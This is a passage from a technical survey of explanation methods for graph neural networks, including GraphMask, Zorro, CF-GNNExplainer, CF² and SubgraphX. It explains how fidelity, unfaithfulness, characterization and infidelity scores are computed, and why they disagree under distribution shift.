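| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
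| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, shared network | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Erasure search looks for the largest set of edges it can delete without changing the prediction. The information bottleneck method replaces parts of the computation with noise. For the methods with soft scores, Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose the cutoff that gave the best F1 on separate validation data, so a badly chosen cutoff doesn't explain GNNExplainer's low recall.

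The two GraphMask rows isolate the effect of sharing, since both versions use gates and a learned baseline. The shared network succeeds because it can't single out one black edge. All the outer nodes start with the same representation, so all black edges send the same message and must get the same gate. Masking every blue edge would give wrong answers on graphs where blue is more common, so the network has to keep both colours. Sharing isn't the only way to avoid the problem, since Integrated Gradients also found most of the edges without fitting a mask.

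Schlichtkrull and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a real three-layer GNN that answers questions from a set of documents. Its nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities. Some edges link mentions that have matching text, appear in the same document or refer to the same entity, but about 74% link mentions with none of these connections. GraphMask kept 27% of the messages, and accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%. The table shows how each explainer's total score was divided between the layers, and how accurate the GNN was when the researchers dropped all the edges in one layer.

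| Layer | GNNExplainer | GraphMask | Accuracy without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 4.3% | 51.6% | 33.1% |
| Middle | 11.9% | 28.8% | 41.6% |
| Top | 83.8% | 19.6% | 52.0% |

GNNExplainer gave most of its score to the layer that the GNN needed least. In most cases, it could reproduce the prediction by keeping only top-layer edges that pointed to the predicted answer. When GraphMask was fitted to each example separately, 91.0% of the edges it kept were also in the top layer.

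The accuracy figures may exaggerate how much information the bottom layer carries. Accuracy was 45.2% when GraphMask's selected messages were removed from every layer, but 33.1% when only the bottom layer was dropped. If the first test replaced the removed messages with learned baselines and the second did not, part of the 26-point loss came from the deletion itself rather than from the missing information.

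PGExplainer also shares a network, but takes as input the GNN's final representations, which already reflect the whole computation. GraphMask's gates use only what was available when the GNN computed the message. Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that access to later layers makes hindsight bias possible, which would leave PGExplainer only partly protected against it. They did not test PGExplainer on the counting task.

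### Testing a mask with random values

Funke and colleagues object to a different part of the usual procedure, filling the unselected features with zeros. Their example is a model that adds one feature from each of four nodes and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. An explanation that selects nothing passes the zero-filling test, because the total is then 0 and the output is still 1. Changing one of the unselected features to −1 changes the output, so the features did matter.

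Their method, Zorro, looks for a set of nodes and a set of features that fix the prediction whatever the other values are. It tests a candidate by giving the GNN

Y = X ⊙ M + Z ⊙ (1 − M)

M is a hard mask with a 1 where both the node and the feature are in the explanation. Each entry of Z is drawn at random from the values that the same feature takes elsewhere in the dataset. The score, called RDT-Fidelity after rate–distortion theory, is the share of random draws of Z for which the GNN still predicts its original label. Zorro starts with nothing selected and repeatedly adds the node or feature that raises the score most, until the score reaches a target such as 0.85 or 0.98. It uses 100 draws per test and needs no gradients or fractional weights.

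On Cora, a citation network, Funke and colleagues used a graph convolutional network, a common GNN design. GNNExplainer's masks preserved the label for 89% of nodes when the removed features were set to zero, but for only 71% of random fillings. With a target of 0.98, Zorro's masks scored 100% and 97%. The comparison on random fillings favours Zorro because Zorro optimises that score. It also depends on how GNNExplainer's soft masks are converted to hard ones, and keeping the top half of their entries raised GNNExplainer's score to 86%. Stronger evidence comes from retraining the GNN on the ten features that Zorro selected most often, which gave 72% accuracy, compared with 79% with all 1,433 features.

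Zorro replaces feature values with random draws and leaves every edge in place. On Tree-Cycles, all nodes have identical features, so a draw would return the same value and the test could not detect any dependence on structure. Drawing each value separately can also produce combinations of features that no real node has.

The same study found a problem with using planted motifs as the right answer, because an explanation can match the motif closely even when the GNN has not learned to recognise it. Funke and colleagues ran explainers on a GNN at several stages of training on BA-Community. A simple gradient method picked out house nodes with a precision of 0.94 when the GNN's weights were still random, and 0.87 after training. Zorro scored 0 before training but 0.92 after 200 rounds, when the GNN still misclassified every house node.

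Zorro can also set aside the parts it has selected and search again. For about half of the 300 nodes tested, it found two to ten explanations that shared no selected values and all reached the 0.85 target.

### The smallest deletion that flips the prediction

Counterfactual methods look for a change to the input that would have led to a different prediction. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, search for the smallest set of edges whose deletion changes a node's label. The mask P has a 0 for each deleted edge and a 1 for each edge that stays, and the loss is

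L = −1[label unchanged] · NLL + β · (number of edges deleted)

NLL is minus the logarithm of the probability that the GNN gives the original label after the deletions. The bracketed term is 1 until the label flips and 0 afterwards, so training first lowers the original label's probability. After the flip, only the size term remains, which favours restoring edges. CF-GNNExplainer learns fractional weights but rounds them to 0 or 1 before checking the label, so every flip it reports happens on a graph with no partly deleted edges. It returns the smallest deletion that flips the label in up to 500 steps, and the user does not have to choose a size.

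Lucic and colleagues tested it on Tree-Cycles, Tree-Grid and BA-Shapes. The successful deletions removed between 1.5 and 2.4 edges on average. For nodes in the motifs, at least 94% of the explanations were correct, meaning that they removed only motif edges. But the method found no flip for 21% of the nodes in Tree-Cycles, 7% in Tree-Grid and 39% in BA-Shapes. Random deletion found a flip for every node, so flips did exist, although on BA-Shapes it removed about 500 edges.

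A small change that flips a prediction might also exploit a weakness in the GNN, as an adversarial attack does. Lucic and colleagues treat the high accuracy as evidence that their explanations are informative and not adversarial. Measuring that accuracy requires a planted motif, so a user with real data can't repeat the check. Their version handles only node classification and edge deletions, so it can't detect when adding an edge would flip a prediction.

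Tan and colleagues combined this kind of search with GNNExplainer's in a method called CF², for counterfactual and factual reasoning. The mask has to be sufficient and necessary at the same time. Let ŷ be the original label and s the most probable other label. The two parts of the loss are

L_f = max(0, γ + P(s | kept part) − P(ŷ | kept part))

L_c = max(0, γ + P(ŷ | rest) − P(s | rest))

The first is zero when ŷ beats s by at least γ on the explanation alone. The second is zero when s beats ŷ by at least γ on what remains without it. CF² then minimises

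‖M‖₁ + ‖F‖₁ + λ(αL_f + (1 − α)L_c)

where M and F are the edge and feature masks, α sets the balance between sufficiency and necessity, and λ sets how much both matter compared with size. Tan and colleagues used γ = 0.5 and α = 0.6, and kept the parts with final weights above 0.5.

In the toy model, edge 1 alone makes both parts zero, because it gives the original label a probability of 0.88 and the other two edges give it only 0.14. Adding edge 2 would raise the probability further but wouldn't reduce either part, so the size penalty excludes it. The penalty also excludes edge 3, so the user again doesn't see the evidence against the prediction.

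The combined loss can produce explanations with odd fragments of motifs. For example, the GNN from the first section assigns a class when it detects motif A or motif B. In a graph that contains both, motif A alone is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary, because B remains when A is removed. The smallest mask that satisfies both conditions may contain all of A and a single edge of B, since removing those edges from the graph breaks both motifs. The user would see one complete motif and a stray edge, although the GNN detected two motifs.

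Tan and colleagues selected molecules in which nitrobenzene determined the label. On these, CF² masks were sufficient in 100% of cases and necessary in 97%, but only 65% of the edges they kept belonged to the nitrobenzene. Masks can therefore score almost perfectly on both tests and include many extra edges. Users of CF² also still have to choose the mask's size indirectly, through λ, which Tan and colleagues set anywhere from 20 to 1,000, depending on the dataset.

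### Searching subgraphs without a mask

SubgraphX, introduced by Yuan and colleagues, evaluates subgraphs directly. It starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time. If a removal splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece. The possible removals form a tree of subgraphs too large to search completely, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, which favors branches that have scored well but still tries some it has rarely visited. Each path ends when the subgraph is small enough, and SubgraphX returns the best one it has found.

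The score is an estimate of the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much a player contributes to a team. The subgraph is one player, and each nearby node outside it is another. SubgraphX samples groups S of those outside nodes and averages the difference that the subgraph makes:

(1/T) Σ [f(S with the subgraph) − f(S)]

Here f is the GNN's probability for the predicted label, and T is the number of samples, which Yuan and colleagues set to 100. The Shapley value handles the GNN that detects motif A or B better than a single deletion does. A adds to f only when B is absent, and then it accounts for the whole increase, so its Shapley value is about half the total. But SubgraphX considers only connected subgraphs, so its explanation can't include two distant motifs without a path between them.

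SubgraphX leaves a node out by setting the node's features to zero and keeping its edges, because Yuan and colleagues share the concern that GNNs are sensitive to structural changes. In their BA-2motifs data, every node's features are all ones, so the GNN was never trained on nodes whose features are all zeros.

The search is slow. On 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each, SubgraphX took 78 seconds per explanation, nearly five times as long as GNNExplainer. The running time can also grow quickly. In the BA-Community experiment by Funke and colleagues, SubgraphX took over an hour per node, while Zorro took 7 to 15 seconds. On the molecules, removing SubgraphX's explanations lowered the predicted probability by 0.55 on average, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. But GNNExplainer did better in the comparison in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, described above,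 so SubgraphX's advantage depends on the test.

The methods differ in their objectives and in what the GNN receives when they remove part of a graph:

| Method | What it optimises | What replaces a removed part | Hard or soft mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Probability of the predicted label, with a small mask | Nothing for edges; sampled values for features | Soft, then a threshold |
| PGExplainer | Match with the original output across many instances, with a small mask | Nothing | Soft; the user sees the top-ranked edges |
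| GraphMask | Fewest messages that keep the output within a tolerance, across a dataset | A learned baseline message for each layer | Nearly hard |
| Zorro | Share of random fillings that keep the label, with few nodes and features | Random feature values from the dataset; edges stay | Hard |
| CF-GNNExplainer | Fewest edge deletions that flip the label | Nothing | Hard, from rounded soft weights |
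| CF² | Smallest mask that is both sufficient and necessary | Nothing for edges; zeros for features | Soft in training, then hard |
| SubgraphX | Estimated Shapley value of a connected subgraph | Zeros for node features; edges stay | Hard, found by search |

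## How masks are scored: fidelity, infidelity and related measures

The most common scores for a mask require only two extra runs of the GNN, one on the explanation subgraph alone and one on its complement, and no known correct explanation. Suppose a GNN predicts that a molecule is mutagenic with probability 0.92, and an explainer selects 10 of the molecule's 31 bonds. The GNN predicts 0.90 from those 10 bonds alone and 0.35 from the other 21. The explanation does well on both tests, but its exact score depends on how the measure combines the three probabilities.

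### Fidelity and sparsity

Yuan and colleagues set out the standard formulas in their survey. For a graph Gᵢ, let Sᵢ be the explanation subgraph and Cᵢ its complement, and let p be the probability that the GNN gives to the label it predicted for the full graph. The probability versions average over N graphs:

Fidelity+ = (1/N) Σ [p(Gᵢ) − p(Cᵢ)]

Fidelity− = (1/N) Σ [p(Gᵢ) − p(Sᵢ)]

For the molecule, Fidelity+ is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57 and Fidelity− is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02. The accuracy versions count changed labels instead, using a bracket that equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise:

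Fidelity+ (accuracy) = (1/N) Σ 1[label(Cᵢ) ≠ label(Gᵢ)]

Fidelity− (accuracy) = (1/N) Σ 1[label(Sᵢ) ≠ label(Gᵢ)]

If there are only two labels, the molecule keeps its label at 0.90 and loses it at 0.35, so the mask gets the best possible scores, 1 for Fidelity+ and 0 for Fidelity−. Fidelity+ would still be 1 if the complement gave 0.49, but it would be 0 if the complement gave 0.51.

Sparsity is the average share of the graph that the explanation leaves out:

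Sparsity = (1/N) Σ (1 − |Sᵢ| / |Gᵢ|)

The bars count edges, nodes or features. For the molecule, sparsity is 1 − 10/31, or 0.68.

Some papers report the same quantities under other names. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines the probability of sufficiency as the percentage of graphs whose explanation alone gives the original prediction, and the probability of necessity as the percentage whose prediction changes when the explanation is removed. With hard masks, the probability of sufficiency equals 1 minus the accuracy version of Fidelity−, and the probability of necessity equals the accuracy version of Fidelity+. The 97% sufficiency and 72% necessity that Tan and colleagues reported for GNNExplainer therefore correspond to a Fidelity− of 0.03 and a Fidelity+ of 0.72.

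Other papers keep the names but change the formulas. *GInX-Eval* (2023) takes the absolute value of each difference, which matters when an edit raises the probability. If the 10 bonds alone gave 0.99, the standard Fidelity− would be −0.07, which counts as better than an exact match, while the absolute version would be 0.07, worse than the original 0.02. The choice also affects how evidence against a prediction is scored. In the toy model used to explain GNNExplainer, removing edge 3 raises the probability from 0.77 to 0.90, so an explanation containing only edge 3 gets a Fidelity+ of −0.13 from the standard formula and 0.13 from the absolute one.

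*GInX-Eval* also uses the probability of the true label instead of the predicted one. When there are two labels and the score uses absolute differences, either probability gives the same result, because the two add up to 1. With more labels, the score for a misclassified graph is based on the probability of a label the GNN did not predict.

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) swaps the two accuracy formulas, so its Fidelity+ counts the labels that change when the GNN receives only the explanation. By that formula, the molecule gets a Fidelity+ of 0, the worst possible value if higher is better.

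None of these formulas specifies how to remove part of a graph. *MEGAN* (Teufel, Torresi and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers usually compute Fidelity+ by setting the features of the removed nodes and edges to zero, although zero may be an ordinary value for those features. Teufel and colleagues avoid this problem by switching off parts of the explanation inside the network, but this works only because their GNN uses its own explanation weights to make the prediction.

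Deleting parts of a graph also can't produce every change. Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, looked separately at the two classes of BA-2motifs, whose graphs contain either a house or a five-node ring. Removing the parts their method selected changed the predicted label of every house graph but of far fewer ring graphs. They point out that no deletion can turn a ring into a house, because the house has an extra edge. If a GNN predicts "ring" whenever it detects no house, even a perfect explanation of a ring graph has a Fidelity+ of 0 under the accuracy formula.

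### Unfaithfulness and the characterization score

Fidelity− follows the probability of a single label. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) instead compares the whole set of label probabilities before and after the edit, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

Unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−KL), where KL = Σ_c P_c log(P_c / Q_c)

P_c is the original probability of label c, and Q_c is its probability when the GNN is given only the explanation. Higher unfaithfulness is worse. For the molecule, P is (0.92, 0.08) and Q is (0.90, 0.10), so the divergence is 0.0024 and the unfaithfulness is about 0.002. If the explanation alone gave the first label a probability of 0.99, unfaithfulness would rise to 0.094, although the standard Fidelity− would improve.

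The two measures can differ much more when there are three labels. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the explanation alone gives 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39. Fidelity− is 0 because the predicted label's probability is unchanged, but unfaithfulness is 0.75 because the other two probabilities have swapped. That swap would matter to a user who cares about the second most likely diagnosis, for example.

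Unfaithfulness tests only sufficiency. The molecule would still score 0.002 if the complement alone gave 0.90, even though the GNN could then make the same prediction without any of the selected bonds.

The characterization score combines both tests. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* credits it to Amara and colleagues and gives the general formula, a weighted harmonic mean:

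C = (w₊ + w₋) / (w₊ / Fidelity+ + w₋ / (1 − Fidelity−))

*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the version with equal weights:

C = 2 × Fidelity+ × (1 − Fidelity−) / (Fidelity+ + 1 − Fidelity−)

With equal weights, the molecule scores 2 × 0.57 × 0.98 / 1.55, or about 0.72. Putting 80% of the weight on Fidelity− raises the score to 0.86, and putting 80% on Fidelity+ lowers it to 0.62.

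The characterization score is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an explanation that fails one test can't score well by passing the other. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, CF-GNNExplainer's subgraphs were necessary in 96% of cases but sufficient in only 7%. The ordinary average of these is 0.52, but the characterization score is 0.13, compared with 0.83 for GNNExplainer.

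The formula works poorly when Fidelity+ is negative. A Fidelity+ of −0.1 and a Fidelity− of 0.5 combine to give −0.25, which is lower than either input. Longa and colleagues use the equally weighted score, which they call f1-fidelity, for graph classification. For node classification they use only the sufficiency part, because the complement may not contain the node whose label they want to explain. They rescale that part to run from 0 to 1. With two labels, an explanation that reproduces the original probability gets 0.67. To get 1, it would have to raise the probability of the correct label from 0.5 to 1, so this scale gives higher scores to explanations that make the GNN more confident than it was.

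### How the cutoff changes the scores

Most explainers produce soft masks, so the evaluator has to choose a cutoff before computing these scores. The table continues the molecule example with invented but plausible probabilities. Every row uses the same soft mask, and only the number of bonds above the cutoff changes.

| Bonds kept | Sparsity | Probability from the kept bonds | Probability from the rest | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Characterization score |
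|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 31 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The last row keeps the whole molecule and gets the best scores, although it explains nothing. The whole graph always has a Fidelity− and an unfaithfulness of 0, because the GNN receives its original input. On the accuracy version, the whole graph's Fidelity+ is 1 whenever the GNN gives an emptied graph a different label, so its characterization score is also 1, the maximum. The probability version of Fidelity+ doesn't always favour the whole graph. In the toy model, edges 1 and 2 get 0.65 and all three edges get 0.50, because removing all three also removes the evidence against the label. Still, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues warn that fidelity means little unless sparsity is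 reported with it.

In *PAGE*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how often the GNN gave an explanation the same label as the full graph, using the larger set of mutagenicity molecules and several cutoffs for how much of each graph to keep. GNNExplainer's explanations got the same label 65.0% of the time when half of each graph was kept and 78.3% when 90% was kept. The cutoff also changed which method scored higher. Gem, an explainer that generates subgraphs with a neural network, scored 66.4% to 63.5% for Qiu and colleagues' own method when both kept half the graph, but 81.8% to 83.4% when both kept 90%.

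Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing explainers at the same sparsity, for instance by keeping the same percentage of edges from every mask. This prevents a method from scoring better just by selecting more edges, but the chosen percentage may suit some graphs better than others. For example, a GNN might need six bonds for its prediction on one molecule and twenty on another.

Longa and colleagues average each mask's scores over many cutoffs rather than choosing one. They rescale the mask so that its weights run from 0 to 1, then score the hard masks produced by cutoffs of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. Before rescaling, they discard masks whose highest and lowest weights differ by less than 0.001, since rescaling would turn these tiny differences into large ones.

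The average depends on the spacing of the weights as well as their order. In the toy model, suppose one mask gives edges 1, 2 and 3 weights of 1, 0 and 0.5, and another gives them 1, 0 and 0.1. Both rank edge 1 first and edge 3 second, so a user who is shown only the top one or two edges sees the same edges with either mask. But the first mask keeps edge 3 at about half of the cutoffs and has an average Fidelity+ of 0.54, while the second keeps it at about a tenth of them and has an average of 0.61.

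### The two meanings of infidelity

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both use "infidelity" to mean Fidelity−. In most other research on explanations, the word refers to a measure that Yeh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, which tests whether importance scores correctly predict how much the output will change. To keep the two apart, the second can go by the name perturbation infidelity. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it as

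Infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

The input is x, and I is a random perturbation that specifies how much to remove from each part of x. The model's score for the label is s, and φ lists each part's importance score. The product φ·I adds up the importance scores of the removed parts to give the predicted drop in s. The square bracket contains the actual drop.

Suppose an explainer scores every bond in the molecule, and the scores add up to 0.60 for the 10 selected bonds and 0.32 for the rest. Removing the selected bonds should lower the probability by 0.60. It actually falls by 0.57, giving a squared error of 0.0009. Removing the other bonds should lower it by 0.32, but it falls by only 0.02, giving a squared error of 0.09. If these two perturbations are equally likely, the perturbation infidelity is about 0.045, compared with a Fidelity− of 0.02.

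Mask weights usually make poor values of φ, because a weight of 0.7 does not mean that removing the bond would lower the probability by 0.7. If all 10 selected bonds had that weight, the predicted drop from removing them would be 7, but a probability can fall by at most 1. Perturbation infidelity suits explainers that estimate the size of each part's effect, while Fidelity+ and Fidelity− need only a selected subgraph.

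*Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022) adapts the measure to graphs and gives the scores that minimise it:

φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (s(x) − s(x − I))]

This is the least-squares formula for predicting drops in the output from the perturbations that caused them, and it requires the first matrix to have an inverse. In the toy model, if each perturbation deletes one edge and all three are equally likely, the best scores are the drops from deleting each edge alone: 0.63 for edge 1, 0.04 for edge 2 and −0.13 for edge 3. Unlike GNNExplainer's mask, these scores separate strong from weak support and mark edge 3 as evidence against the label.

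The best scores depend on the perturbations. For example, the GNN that assigns a class when it detects motif A or motif B might be given a graph that contains both. If each perturbation removes only one motif, the output doesn't change, so the best score for each motif is 0. If the perturbations remove A, B and both together equally often, the best score for each motif is a third of the drop in output when both are removed. Even these scores are wrong for all three perturbations, because no pair of fixed numbers can represent the fact that either motif is enough.

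Yeh and colleagues also measure max-sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. An explanation that never changes has zero max-sensitivity but is useless. However, they show that reducing sensitivity in a suitable way can also lower perturbation infidelity, so stability and accuracy don't always conflict.

### Why scores disagree about the same mask

Comparing masks at the same sparsity doesn't make Fidelity+ and Fidelity− agree. Yuan and colleagues ran several explainers on BA-2motifs at a sparsity of 0.7 and included randomly selected subgraphs for comparison:

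| Method | Fidelity+ (higher is better) | Fidelity− (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| PGExplainer | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| SubgraphX | 0.86 | 0.07 |

PGExplainer had the best Fidelity− of any method they tested on this dataset, but its Fidelity+ was far worse than random. Its subgraphs were nearly enough for the prediction, yet the GNN could usually do without them. Random deletion also lowered the probability by 0.49, so a large drop by itself is weak evidence that an explainer found anything important. (The edited graphs may be so unlike the training data that the GNN responds to their strangeness, which is the subject of the next section.)

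Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues found a similar split. On average, their method's Fidelity+ was about three times the best competitor's, but GNNExplainer had better Fidelity− on every dataset except BA-2motifs. They chose each of their masks from a set of candidates by Fidelity+, which gave their method an advantage on that score.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that even scores for the same property can disagree. They write every sufficiency score as an average change in output over a set of edited graphs. The scores differ in which edits they allow and in how they measure the change:

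| Sufficiency score | Edit outside the explanation | Measure of change |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | Set all features to zero | KL divergence over all labels |
| Fidelity− | Delete all edges and set all features to zero | Probability of the predicted label |
| Robust Fidelity− | Delete a random subset of edges | Probability of the predicted label |
| Probability of sufficiency | Multiply each part by its mask weight | Whether the label stays the same |

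Fidelity+, robust Fidelity+ and the probability of necessity make the corresponding edits inside the explanation.

These differences can be as large as the measure of change allows. Suppose the edits used in one score never affect the output, but another edit to the complement reverses the prediction. The explanation is then perfectly sufficient under the first score, but gets the worst possible rating under a score that uses only the other edit. Azzolin and colleagues prove this in general for GNNs where such an edit exists, which they argue is common. The proof shows that extreme disagreement is possible, but not how often it occurs between scores used in practice.

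They therefore ran an experiment on Motif2, a synthetic dataset where each graph has a base, such as a tree or a wheel, and one of three motifs, which determines its label. They tested LECI, GSAT and CIGA, three GNNs that select a subgraph with one part of the network and predict from it with another. One version of the sufficiency score could only delete random edges from the complement, while the other could also replace the complement with that of another graph. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 100 is best, and repeated the test on graphs with a type of base missing from the training data.

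| Test graphs | Allowed edits | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bases | Replacement and deletion | 81 | 78 | 65 |
| Familiar bases | Deletion only | 82 | 84 | 73 |
| New bases | Replacement and deletion | 83 | 76 | 85 |
| New bases | Deletion only | 88 | 79 | 86 |

LECI came first on familiar bases when the score allowed replacement, but GSAT came first when it allowed only deletion. On new bases, the same change moved CIGA from first place to second, behind LECI. The gaps were two or three points and the standard deviations over five training runs were between 1 and 9, so chance could explain some of these reversals. The changes in the scores themselves are better established. GSAT's rise from 78 to 84 is large compared with its standard deviations of 1 and 2. On another dataset, made from coloured images of handwritten digits, the three GNNs ranked in the same order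 in every test.

Azzolin and colleagues warn that a company could use this freedom to choose the edits that make its explanations look most faithful, and keep that choice secret. They suggest stricter tests for high-stakes uses, such as ones that allow any change to the complement and count any change in the label probabilities. An explanation that passes a strict test perfectly also passes the looser ones, but the reverse isn't true.

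Shanklin and colleagues think the disagreement comes from the explanations themselves, because highlighting a subgraph doesn't specify a claim about the model. They prove that Fidelity−, Fidelity+ and perturbation infidelity can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others. (They call the first two sufficiency and comprehensiveness.) For the GNN that detects motif A or motif B, motif A alone does better on Fidelity−, while a single edge from each motif does better on Fidelity+.

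In their view, the right score depends on what the explanation is for. A chemist needs a necessary subgraph to learn which bonds to change so that the GNN no longer calls a molecule mutagenic, and a sufficient one to learn whether the GNN would give the same label to other molecules with the same group. Sufficiency is preferably tested by replacing the rest of the molecule. The law can also partly determine the choice. Shanklin and colleagues' main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons for the decision.

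### Fidelity+ and irrelevant edges

A necessity score should fall when an explainer adds useless edges to a good explanation. Azzolin and colleagues show that Fidelity+ doesn't, using a line of nodes:

u₁ ← u₂ ← u₃ ← … ← u₁₁

A one-layer GNN predicts a label for u₁, so nothing beyond u₂ can affect the prediction. The ideal explanation is the single edge from u₂ to u₁, while a bad one could include all ten edges.

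To compute Fidelity+, we delete the explanation and run the GNN again. Deleting the single edge leaves u₁ without any messages, and so does deleting all ten edges. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4 in one case, it does in the other, and both explanations score 0.5. Fidelity− doesn't distinguish them either, because both keep the one edge that matters. The characterization score is therefore also the same. Only sparsity differs, at 0.9 for the good explanation and 0 for the bad one.

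The same limitation applies to Robust Fidelity+, a variant from *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) that the next section describes. Robust Fidelity+ deletes each edge in the explanation independently with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.3, the edge from u₂ to u₁ is deleted in 30% of trials, no matter how many other edges the explanation contains.

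Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges, b, chosen at random from the explanation. With b = 1, this always removes the important edge from the one-edge explanation, but removes it from the ten-edge explanation only a tenth of the time. The average change in output is therefore ten times smaller for the bad ten-edge explanation.

The number b has to stay the same for all explanations. If it grew in proportion to the explanation, larger explanations would lose more edges and the penalty would vanish. If it grew with the input graph, the score would depend on parts of the graph outside the explanation. For example, suppose an explanation has two edges, one of them relevant, and b is 10% of the graph's edges. In a graph with 10 edges, the relevant edge disappears half the time. In a graph with 20 edges, both edges always disappear, so the same explanation gets a higher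 score. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set b as a percentage of the average graph size in the dataset.

A comparison of the two necessity scores used GSAT's explanations for Motif2, first keeping the top 30% of edges and then the top 90%. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Score | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Fidelity+ | 18 | 21 |
| Necessity with a fixed number of deletions | 54 | 34 |

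The larger explanations did worse on the new score and slightly better on robust Fidelity+. Only the trends are comparable, because the two scores delete different numbers of edges. The new score deleted a fixed number of edges, equal to 30% of the average graph size, so in an average graph it removed all of the smaller explanation and a third of the larger one. Robust Fidelity+ deleted each explanation edge with a probability of 0.3, which removes about 9% of the graph's edges for the smaller explanation and 27% for the larger one.

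A low value on the new score doesn't prove that an explanation contains irrelevant edges. If a GNN's prediction draws a little evidence from each of many edges, deleting a few may hardly change the output even when every edge contributes. Some GNNs also respond at least slightly to every edge in the graph, so no edge is strictly irrelevant to their output.

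## Fidelity computed on graphs unlike the training data

As noted above, deleting random parts of the BA-2motifs graphs hurt the prediction about as much as deleting the parts GNNExplainer chose. One possible reason is distribution shift, a difference between the training graphs and later inputs. The GNN had learned only from intact graphs, but Fidelity− runs it on the explanation alone, and Fidelity+ runs it on the graph with the explanation removed. A GNN's test accuracy is measured on graphs like those in its training set, so it doesn't show how reliable the output is in either case.

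### How an unrelated mask can win

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues examine this problem in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. One of their examples is the nitro group in the larger set of mutagenicity molecules. If NO2 is what makes a molecule mutagenic, the ideal explanation has only two edges, the bonds between the nitrogen and its two oxygens. To compute Fidelity−, we give the GNN only these three atoms instead of a typical molecule of about 30. The nitrogen no longer receives a message from the carbon it is normally attached to. If the GNN sums its node features to classify the graph, it sums over about a tenth of the usual number of atoms. The GNN could then assign "mutagenic" a low probability just because the fragment is much smaller than the molecules it was trained on, and a correct mask would get a bad score.

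The opposite error happens when a useless mask gets a good score. Deleting unimportant bonds can break a molecule into pieces that confuse the GNN, which raises Fidelity+. An irrelevant fragment can also happen to get the right label, which improves Fidelity−. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which both scores favour the wrong mask:

| Mask for one molecule | Fidelity+ (higher is better) | Fidelity− (lower is better) | Fidelity+ minus Fidelity− |
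|---|---|---|---|
| The chemical group treated as the right answer | 0.619 | 0.627 | −0.008 |
| A mask without the label information | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.727 |

Compared with the whole molecule, the unrelated fragment alone slightly raised the label's probability, while the supposedly correct fragment lowered it by 0.627.

Another possible explanation for this example is that the GNN did not rely on the chemical group alone. The GNNs in these experiments classified only 81% to 82% of the test molecules correctly, and the counts above showed that nitro groups alone are a poor rule for predicting mutagenicity. The table shows that fidelity disagrees with the chemists' answer, but not which of them is wrong about the GNN.

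*GNNInterpreter* provides separate evidence that GNNs can be confident about very strange graphs. It generates graphs that a GNN assigns strongly to a chosen class, normally with a term that keeps them similar to the training data. Without that term, the graph generated for the mutagen class contained no NO2, yet its logit was much higher than that of the graph generated with the term.

### A classifier that is right on every ordinary graph

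The appendix of *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* gives a toy example. Each graph has 100 numbered nodes, and each pair of nodes is joined with probability 0.5, which produces about 2,475 edges. A ring that visits all the nodes in numerical order is then added with probability q. The label is 1 if the graph contains this ring and has at least 1,250 edges, and 0 otherwise, and the classifier applies this rule exactly. Random graphs of this kind almost never have fewer than 1,250 edges, so in practice only the ring matters.

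The right explanation for a label of 1 is the 100-edge ring. But the ring alone is below the 1,250-edge limit, so the classifier labels it 0. The classifier also labels the graph 0 when the ring is deleted. Fidelity+ and Fidelity− are therefore both 1, and their difference, which Zheng and colleagues use as a combined score, is 0.

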